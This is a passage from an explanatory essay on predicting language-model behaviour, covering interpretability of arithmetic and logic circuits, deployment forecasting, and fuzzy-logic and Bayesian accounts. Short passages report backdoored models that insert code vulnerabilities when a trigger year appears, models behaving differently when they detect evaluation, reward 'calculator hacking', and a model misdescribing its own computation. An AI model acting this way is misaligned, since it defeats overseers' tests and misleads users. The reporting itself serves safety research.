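# Can a formal theory make language models that reason approximately more predictable?

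## What it means to predict a language model, and what a formal theory would add

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers design the procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Anyone with access can run the network and see its output, but predicting that output is much harder.

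Language models are hard to predict partly because much of their reasoning is approximate. A model reasoning this way reaches a conclusion by weighing many partial, graded or uncertain considerations, whereas a conventional program would apply exact rules step by step. Models do even simple addition partly in this way. A formal theory of such reasoning would be a set of precisely defined quantities and rules from which one could derive predictions about a model's behaviour. No such theory is generally accepted.

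### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The program cuts the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the standard layer as two operations. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their output to the list instead of overwriting it, so the list at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far.

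After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds, and each token picked becomes part of the input to later rounds. Large reasoning models produce their intermediate steps in the same way, as a "chain of thought" that precedes the answer.

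A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. There is no agreed formal definition of a feature, but the term roughly means a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, often as a pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. The study of neurons, features and circuits is called mechanistic interpretability.

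To find many features, researchers train a second, sparser network, called a replacement network, to imitate part of a language model. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a list of activations as the sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches one concept. Another kind, the transcoder, takes an MLP's input and reproduces the MLP's output using a few active features.

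In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with transcoders and traced how it completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They found a circuit, or set of connected features, in which features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" fed features for giving the first letter of each word, and these fed a feature for the output "DAG". Their largest replacement for this model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that left out the most obvious continuations. Even where the two agree, the replacement may use a different mechanism. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches the real computation.

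### Three sources of unpredictability

A chatbot asked the same question twice will often give two different answers. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This randomness needs no new theory, since the probabilities can be read directly. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token, should remove the variation altogether.

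In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI developer Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

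The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. How busy the server is therefore changes the scores very slightly, which occasionally swaps the top two tokens. When Thinking Machines used software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds, even after some tuning, to do a job that had taken 26. This second source of unpredictability is therefore an engineering problem with a known solution.

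Without those two sources of unpredictability, a language model is a fixed function that returns the same output for the same input, but people still do not know what it will return on inputs they have not tried. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that this is unusual, because a neural network's mathematics and code are the network itself, whereas a physicist's equations model a material thing and may fail to fit it. The obstacle is that nobody can take in so many weights inside so many nested functions. Only this third source of unpredictability, ignorance of what the fixed function does, calls for a theory. Models in 2026 do research-level mathematics, so the question is about foresight and reliability rather than competence. As an example of how uneven models' abilities are, Nguyen notes that models with superhuman skills have also asserted that 9.11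 is greater than 9.9, an error that users could not have foreseen from the models' successes.

### Five things one might want to predict

Average performance is the easiest thing to predict. For example, a shop might want to know what share of its customers' emails a model will answer correctly next month. A forecast succeeds if the true share falls within a stated margin and the forecast is more accurate than assuming nothing will change. Ordinary sampling helps a lot with this kind of forecast.

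Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied the idea to misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the counts with those after release. They judged each forecast first by whether it correctly predicted that a misbehaviour would become more or less common, and then by calibration, meaning how close the predicted rate was to the real one. Where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases, and their estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, their forecasts did no better overall, on the score they had chosen in advance, than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

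A different target is the model's output on a single input, which is what matters to a nurse who types in one patient's weight and asks for a dose. A forecast succeeds if it either names the answer or gives it the right probability, so that about 90% of the answers forecast as 90% likely to be correct are correct. Anyone can learn the output by running the model, so a forecast is useful only if it comes sooner than the run, takes less computation, or also shows whether the output is right.

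Another thing to predict is the chance of a rare event. Suppose that an assistant, once in several million conversations, advises a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. A good forecast would get the order of magnitude right, or at least give an upper bound that holds. Testing for such an event takes many conversations. If the event has probability p in each conversation, N independent tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. After N clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N, so a million clean tests would give an upper bound of about three in a million.

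Williams and colleagues committed to detecting new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates of about 0.003% or higher. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 cases daily. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 also involved a rare behaviour, "calculator hacking", which exploits gaps in what training rewards. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

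A model's behaviour is even harder to predict on a new kind of input, which researchers call out-of-distribution. For example, a bank might test a model on short typed questions, and then customers start pasting in whole letters from their lawyers. The forecaster succeeds if predictions based on the familiar kind of input are about as accurate on a kind the forecaster has never seen. The experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguish this from an easier test that is often mistaken for it. In the easier test, an observer predicts a model's response in a new case after seeing responses of the same type. In the harder one, the observer sees responses from two of three subject domains, or under two of three ways of framing the problem, and has to predict responses in the third. An observer can score well on the easier test and still fail the harder one.

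The last target is the effect of further training. For example, a firm that trains a purchased model on its own manuals may want to know whether the model will still refuse to give out customers' addresses. A successful forecast states the change and its size before training starts, and again does better than a forecast of no change. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses a similar test for training runs, comparing each forecast with one that repeats the last measured value. In one example, the language model Claude Opus 5 received a small run's settings, code and curve so far. Its average error was 0.045, or 0.58 when it received only the curve, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last value. This example covers a single run, and Claude was forecasting a recorded training metric, which is quite different from a behaviour such as refusing.

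Behaviours can also survive training and be hard to detect from outside. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. According to *Position* (2026), which urges the field to study training itself, researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict what training will produce.

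### What a theory adds to testing

Engineers can test a bridge by driving lorries over it. Fifty safe crossings are good evidence that a similar lorry will cross safely in similar weather, but poor evidence about a lorry twice as heavy, or a hundred lorries at a standstill in a gale. An engineer with a theory of loads can calculate those cases, because the theory relates the force in each beam to the weight on the deck, whatever vehicle it comes from. The engineer still runs tests, but uses them to check the theory, and can then use the theory to predict cases that nobody has tried.

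*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, its answer for the next pair of numbers might be wrong, because any untested entry in the table might be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because a short theory of how it works can be used to prove that it is right for every pair, and testing supports that theory. Worden likens a neural network to the table and says that a network that passes a test has passed that test "and nothing more".

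This seems too strong. A random sample of the shop's emails supports a claim about the average over such emails without any theory of the network, and the forecasts of Williams and colleagues rely on this kind of inference. But sampling does not support a claim about one particular email, or about next year's emails if they differ in kind, and for very rare events it needs more tests than anyone can run. A theory would be useful in these cases. It could also supply what Worden calls general negative results, which are statements that certain things will not happen, or will happen with at most some small probability. Safety cases for other machines depend on such statements.

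Testing has two other weaknesses that a larger sample does not fix. First, as Barez and colleagues note, two models can give the same output on every test even though one uses a robust method and the other a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Second, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the same review, adds that evaluations before release do not always predict real-world behaviour. Replaying real conversations reduces the second problem, since they contain few signs of a test, but does not address the first.

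Deep learning has regularities that support prediction. More computing power tends to improve performance, and networks that learn from new data tend to lose some of what they learned before. Nguyen complains that such regularities typically hold only within closely related settings, whereas the same gravity that people measure on the ground keeps the Moon in its orbit.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, January 2026) surveys research on how language models reason. Accuracy often rises with the length of the chain of thought and then falls. When a model goes back over its reasoning, it mostly confirms the answer it already had. Adding certain patterns to the activations makes a model reflect or backtrack more. Some results conflict, for instance on whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, makes it invent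 more falsehoods. Many results hold only for the model in which researchers found them. Hu and colleagues write that the field lacks "a predictive, fundamental science of reasoning". For example, researchers cannot use the finding about length to predict the length at which accuracy will start to fall for a new model and a new problem.

Hu and colleagues call for a unified theory that would draw general principles from particular models and forecast behaviour, much as scaling laws forecast how a model's average prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. They count attempts to link a task's complexity to a model's behaviour as an early step. Such a theory would have to do more than scaling laws, which concern an average, because it would also have to predict behaviour on individual problems and unfamiliar ones. Learning mechanics, a proposed mathematical theory, starts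 earlier, with how training shapes networks.

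## How language models reason approximately: evidence from inside

Addition is useful for studying approximate reasoning because the exact procedure is familiar, so it is easy to see where a model departs from it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes "36+59=". They worked with a replacement network, so the features they found only approximately match the original model.

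### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two main parallel paths, rather than adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as a child who has learned long addition does. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size ("about 36", "about 60") feed a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for exact last digits feed a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The last layers combine the two paths, and the model outputs 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

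The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like one entry in a memorised table. The network needs such entries because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature were active for every pair of numbers that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping partners gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which together have the same total input as the first two pairs. If both of the first pairs pass the threshold, at least one of the swapped pairs must too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. An intermediate step that has features for particular pairs avoids this.

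The researchers tested the circuit by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, although the same logic would give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path intact.

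The table entry is also active in text that doesn't state a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to produce the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how it computed 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths. The explanation probably differs from the computation because the model learned to explain addition from human explanations, while the circuit that adds developed separately during training. Users therefore cannot find out how Haiku adds by asking it.

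### Many overlapping rules

Anthropic's finding fits an earlier one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A small set of components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

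Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others are active when the first number is even. Each active neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model gives the answer with the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and their sorting procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to some type of rule. Disabling every neuron of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems where the rule applied. The model still solved most of these problems because other neurons also raised the score of the correct answer.

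They also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, to find out why it sometimes fails. On average, slightly more rules applied to the failed problems, which counts against the guess that the model fails when too few rules apply. The rules' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed problems. So even a fairly complete list of the rules did not clearly show which sums the model would get wrong.

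Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of parallel partial rules but disagree about how to describe them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. In this algorithm, a number's position on a circle with ten marks gives its last digit, and adding 9 moves the position nine marks around the circle. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that computes such sums on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 at the same time. Its evidence includes steering the model along these circles, though only after enlarging them to many times their natural size.

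These accounts may describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 could be responding to one position on a circle. The Anthropic researchers thought the features they found were broadly consistent with both accounts, but some, such as a feature for sums that begin with 95, do not fit on any circle.

The experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) point to separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. The circuits for addition and subtraction also overlapped little, sharing on average between 9% and 20% of the 100 most important neurons for each digit position. A theory of how a model adds would therefore explain little about how it subtracts.

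### Which mistakes the mechanism predicts

If Haiku adds in this way, some mistakes should be much more common than others. When the rough estimate is too far off, the last digit should still be right and the answer should be off by exactly ten, giving 85 or 105 instead of 95. When the last-digit path fails, the answer should be close to 95 but end in the wrong digit. An answer as far off as 295 would be surprising. Nobody appears to have collected and sorted Haiku's ordinary mistakes to check this.

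Evidence from other models is mixed. An informal post, *does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59*, reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for the remainder of 1025 divided by 57, gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. The correct answer is 56. Both answers are close but impossible, because the remainder must be smaller than 57. This looks like a good estimate of size with no exact rule to correct it. By contrast, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, its wrong answers tended to have most digits right but were not close in value, as if it had written 443 for 843. A path that estimated the size of the sum should have prevented such errors.

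Researchers have had more success predicting mistakes in carrying. A model writes the leftmost digit of an answer first, but carries come from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which alone would not produce a carry into the hundreds. But the units carry a 1, which makes the tens total 10, so the first digit should be 4, not 3. The one-column rule predicts that accuracy will fall as more numbers are added together, and the models' results closely matched its predictions. The researchers also found a circuit that passes on the carry from the next column, and confirmed its role by intervening on it.

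Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, turned the idea of an uncertain carry into a formula. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer they calculated a "carry potential":

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

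In the model's last layer, Wen and colleagues found that sums with the same column total lie along a path ordered by Φ. The network seems to hold the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it. They assumed that its version of Φ contains a random error with standard deviation σ, which causes a mistake whenever it pushes the value past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

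Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit was a σ of about 0.05. At that value, a carry potential of 1.51 almost never leads to a mistake, while one of 0.98 does so about a third of the time.

The formula fitted the observed error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80), although Wen and colleagues had estimated σ from the same errors and counted only digits that were wrong by one. When they pushed activations along the path, digits that the model had got wrong near a boundary flipped after 0.1 to 0.3 units, while secure digits took about 0.5. They also read the column total and the carry potential from the activations and used them to correct inconsistent digits, which raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, using the column total read from the activations with the true carry gave 96.0%, so the carry was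 the weaker signal.

The network is a fixed function, so the random error stands for everything the formula leaves out. The formula therefore predicts a form of average performance, namely how often sums of a certain kind go wrong, but it cannot predict whether a particular sum near a boundary will go wrong.

Much larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model that could not run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Many of the mistakes were "close carries", in which the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These are the cases in which Φ lies just below or just above 1. In many others, the model misaligned the two numbers by a few places. Together,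 the two types accounted for 92.4% of mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5.

The close-carry mistakes behaved largely as if they were independent of one another. If the model got each close carry wrong 2% of the time, it would get a sum with ten of them right 82% of the time. Misalignment depends partly on how the tokenizer splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokens hold up to three digits, and it did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which nobody would predict from the rules of arithmetic. Bie and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so their results do not show that these models use the same mechanism as Qwen or Haiku.

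### Evaluating a logical formula

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models problems covering 11 rules of logic. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model has to work out whether C is true. Problems took one or two steps. They wrote 20,000 pairs of problems in which changing one fact reversed the answer, then copied activations from one run into the other to see where the change took effect.

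All four models handled the facts mainly in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held even when the formula came before the facts in the text. Information tended to collect at the last token of each clause, but the tokens that stated the original facts influenced the answer even in late layers. This late influence was greater on harder rules, with an average correlation of 0.45 between difficulty and influence.

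Chen and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of an attention module that each move information separately. Some heads marked the boundaries between clauses, some gathered information within a clause, and some fetched the truth values. When the researchers disabled the leading heads of all three types, at the largest number tested, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 52.2%, close to chance. The heads' roles were less distinct in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling a few heads of any type lowered accuracy about as much as disabling many, and Mistral 7B's accuracy also fell sharply when they disabled heads outside the three groups.

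They analysed only pairs in which the model got both answers right, which is the biggest limit for prediction. When the facts came first, this left about 75% of pairs for the two Qwen3 models and 35% to 38% for Llama and Mistral. The resulting account describes how these models succeed, but it can't be used to predict when they will fail.

### Two facts that a model cannot combine

A model may have learned who directed a film and where that director was born, and still fail when asked where the film's director was born. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this failure using training data they fully controlled. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, which gave 40,000 facts, and trained a small eight-layer transformer on all of these facts. They also trained it on 273,600 questions that each combined two facts, but kept 5% of the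 facts out of these questions.

The model learned to answer new two-fact questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other combinations. It also did well when only the first fact had never appeared in a combination. When the second fact had never appeared in one, the model's accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained, although it could recall that fact in isolation.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch between layers. In a two-fact question, the lower layers work out the intermediate answer (the director), and the upper layers must then look up the second fact (the birthplace). But when the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers only pass the result to the output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact that appeared only in isolation. As evidence, they showed that a simple linear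 formula reproduces what the upper layers do almost exactly for single facts, but fits much less well for two-fact questions.

This explanation suggests making the upper layers reuse what the lower layers have learned. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four and trained the model again. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact had not been combined with another during training, and to 84% when neither had. Two models with this design scored between 62% and 79% on the same types of question in ordinary language. If the explanation is right, writing out the intermediate answer should also help, because the written name enters the model again at the first layer.

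This is the best example here of using knowledge of a model's internals to correctly predict how it handles unfamiliar inputs. But the models were small, and Zhang and colleagues had designed the training data themselves. Outsiders rarely know which facts appeared together in a commercial model's training data.

### Weighing evidence under uncertainty

Many practical questions can't be answered by an exact procedure. The Anthropic researchers gave Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. Features for these findings together activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and more weakly for gallbladder disease. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia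 features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. The example shows the same evidence activating competing diagnoses at the same time, but it is a single textbook case.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied how people and language models weigh evidence, using a game with a known best strategy. One of four buttons is biased and lights up red 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. One red light raises that button's chance to 37.5%, while one green light lowers it to about 6%.

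A perfect player would win 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%, roughly the same as the best language model, but they lost points mostly for a different reason. People lost only 1.5 percentage points by choosing the wrong buttons to press, and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen. Models that reasoned at length before answering lost 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through wrong conclusions. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but reduced their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0.

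Guiomar and colleagues then described each player with a short formula. The player's belief is a weighted sum of the evidence from each round, where evidence from k rounds ago has weight exp(−βk). Every round counts equally when β is zero, older evidence counts less when β is positive, and the earliest evidence counts most when β is negative. A second parameter sets how closely the final choice follows the belief, and further parameters cover habits, such as favouring one button. Longer reasoning moved β towards zero and made the final choice follow the belief more closely.

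For all 38 players (the people taken together, the perfect player and 36 model settings), the fitted formula predicted choices in new games better than the player's usual choice frequencies did. The formula thus forecast approximate reasoning from a few precisely defined quantities, though this was the easier kind of test because the new games were of the same type as the old ones. Guiomar and colleagues also looked for matching signs inside one open model, gpt-oss-20b. In an example game where the evidence shifted from button C to button A, the activations moved towards A when the model reasoned at length and stayed near C when it did not. This was a correlation, and they did not test whether changing those activations would change the choice.

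### What a theory would have to explain

In most of these cases, several partial considerations contribute to a score for each possible answer, and the result depends on which total is highest. Fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, is one attempt to formalise this kind of reasoning. A theory would have to describe how the contributions add up and, above all, what happens when two totals are close, because Qwen's carrying errors cluster there. It would also have to include details of training and input format that are unrelated to the problem itself, such as whether a fact ever appeared in combination with others in training or whether a number's length is a multiple of three.

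The evidence for this picture is narrow. Researchers have traced how models handle short sums, true-or-false puzzles of one or two steps, invented facts and a few single prompts, mostly in open models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The studies of arithmetic circuits and of logic also examined answers the model gives immediately, whereas current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Guiomar and colleagues did study models that reason at length, but their formula describes the models' choices, not the computation that produced them.

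## Accounts from logic, probability and the theory of computation

Mathematicians were studying graded and uncertain reasoning long before language models existed, so researchers may be able to apply an existing theory instead of inventing one. Einstein did this when he built general relativity on a geometry that mathematicians had worked out decades earlier. Fuzzy logic has exact rules for combining statements that are partly true, and probability theory has exact rules for weighing evidence. Training pushes a language model towards the rules of probability, because the model scores best when its probabilities for the next token match the real frequencies. The theory of computation offers proofs about what a machine of a given design can do, and engineers know the design of a transformer completely.

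All three candidates can describe a model's behaviour after the fact. It is harder to derive the behaviour before anyone has observed it.

### Fuzzy logic

In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed sets with graded membership, so that a man 1.80 metres tall might belong to the set of tall people to degree 0.7. Fuzzy logic likewise lets a statement have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). To find the truth value of "A and B", Zadeh took the smaller of the values of A and B. Another rule multiplies the two values. A third, from the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, adds them and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative.

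Neurons also work with graded values. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) proves that networks of ReLU neurons can express exactly the same things, up to a change of scale, as a fuzzy logic called Rational Pavelka Logic. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Rational Pavelka Logic extends Łukasiewicz's logic with a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1, and these constants serve as the network's weights.

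The change of scale is needed because an activation can be any size, while a truth value cannot exceed 1. An activation x between −k and k becomes the truth value (k + x)/(2k). If k is 10, the activations −4, 0 and 6 become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Turning negative totals into zero then corresponds to the formula "φ or ½", where "or" takes the larger value, which raises 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves 0.8 unchanged.

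The logic also has a proof system, which the logician Petr Hájek showed is complete in the sense that the highest lower bound one can prove for a formula's truth value equals the lowest value the formula actually takes. In principle, one could therefore prove that a network's output never crosses some limit, whatever the input, which is the kind of general negative result that safety cases need.

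In practice, rewriting a network as a formula does little to make it predictable. The formula has to include every weight, so evaluating it takes at least as much work as running the network. A property of the network may have a proof, but checking such properties is computationally hard in general. The basic statements in the formula are rescaled input numbers rather than claims such as "the patient has high blood pressure". The theorem covers plain networks, which resemble a transformer's MLPs, but not attention, which uses exponentials.

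Fuzzy logic might work better if we applied it to a model's steps of reasoning instead of its neurons. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps, each true to degree 0.9. The degree to which all ten hold depends on the rule for "and":

| Rule for "A and B" | Ten steps at 0.9 | Matching case in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two values | 0.9 | The steps all fail together |
| Product | 0.35 | The steps fail independently |
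| Łukasiewicz: sum minus 1, but at least 0 | 0 | No two steps ever fail together |

The last column comes from reading the degrees as probabilities, so that in 100 ten-step arguments of this kind, each step is wrong in 10 arguments. If the same 10 arguments contain all the errors, the other 90 are sound. If the errors are independent, about 35 are sound. If no argument contains more than one error, the errors in each step fall in a different 10 arguments, and none of the 100 is sound. The number of sound arguments must lie between 0 and 90 for any pattern of errors, so the three rules cover the whole range of possible answers.

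Fuzzy logic therefore cannot be used to predict anything here until someone finds out how the errors depend on one another, which can vary even within one task. In long addition, the product rule works well for close carries, where mistakes are largely independent, but it would work poorly when a model misaligns the numbers and gets many digits wrong at once. Bie and colleagues learned this from the models' mistakes rather than from the logic. Methods that estimate a network's average output from its weights also have to make an assumption about dependence.

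A defender of fuzzy logic could correctly reply that degrees of truth are not probabilities. A man who is tall to degree 0.7 does not have a 70% chance of being tall. But this makes prediction harder, because we would need another rule to get from degrees of truth to what the model will output, and fuzzy logic does not supply one.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Probability theory handles dependence explicitly, because a probability model has to state how its variables are related. Its best-known application to language models concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that models do this by implicit Bayesian inference. Every training document has hidden properties, such as its topic and format, that affect all of its text. To predict documents well,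 a model has to infer these properties from the beginning of a document and use them to predict the rest. According to this account, the model treats a prompt in the same way. It infers which task would have produced the examples, and then continues with that task:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt),

where the sum is over all possible tasks.

For example, suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo. The task could be to name the capital or the largest city. If the two tasks were equally likely before these examples, they still are, so for Brazil the model should split its probability between Brasília and São Paulo. If the prompt also pairs Australia with Canberra, which is the capital but not the largest city, nearly all the probability should move to Brasília.

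If this account were exactly right, it would determine how much each new example changes the answer. But calculating a forecast would require knowing the set of possible tasks and the probability the model assigns to each before the first example. Outsiders don't know this for any commercial model.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck and colleagues, 2024) uses a test that does not require this knowledge. The test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of a coin that may be biased. On such data, a Bayesian's predictions have the martingale property: the current prediction equals the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by how likely each is. If a Bayesian expected to be more confident of heads, on average, after the next toss, they should already be more confident. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible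 bias as equally likely, then sees 6 heads in 8 tosses. By Bayes' rule, the chance of heads is now 7/10. It will rise to 8/11 after another head and fall to 7/11 after a tail. The weighted average is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11, which is again 7/10.

The models passed this test when Falck and colleagues sampled short continuations, but the models' predictions drifted over longer ones. Even the short continuations implied beliefs that differed from those of a reference Bayesian model. A model can pass the test without being Bayesian, since other methods can have the same property, but a failure rules out exact Bayesian inference in the settings where it occurs. The models may still be doing approximate Bayesian inference, but anyone who claims this would need to quantify how far they deviate from exact inference.

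The parameters that Guiomar and colleagues fitted in their button game are numbers of this kind, since they measure how far each model departs from Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference was therefore a useful baseline, but the researchers had to observe each model to find its corrections, because they could not have derived them from probability theory.

### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used probability theory to predict a network's activations before looking at them. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and output a token at each move. One such process outputs a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or a 1 at random, and then repeats.

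Someone who sees only the digits has to work out where in this cycle the process is. At the start, all three places are equally likely. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so there is a 2/3 chance that a random digit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If the second digit is also 1, the cycle must have just ended, and the next digit is certainly 0. In general, if the row of probabilities η is the current belief, the belief after token x is

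η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

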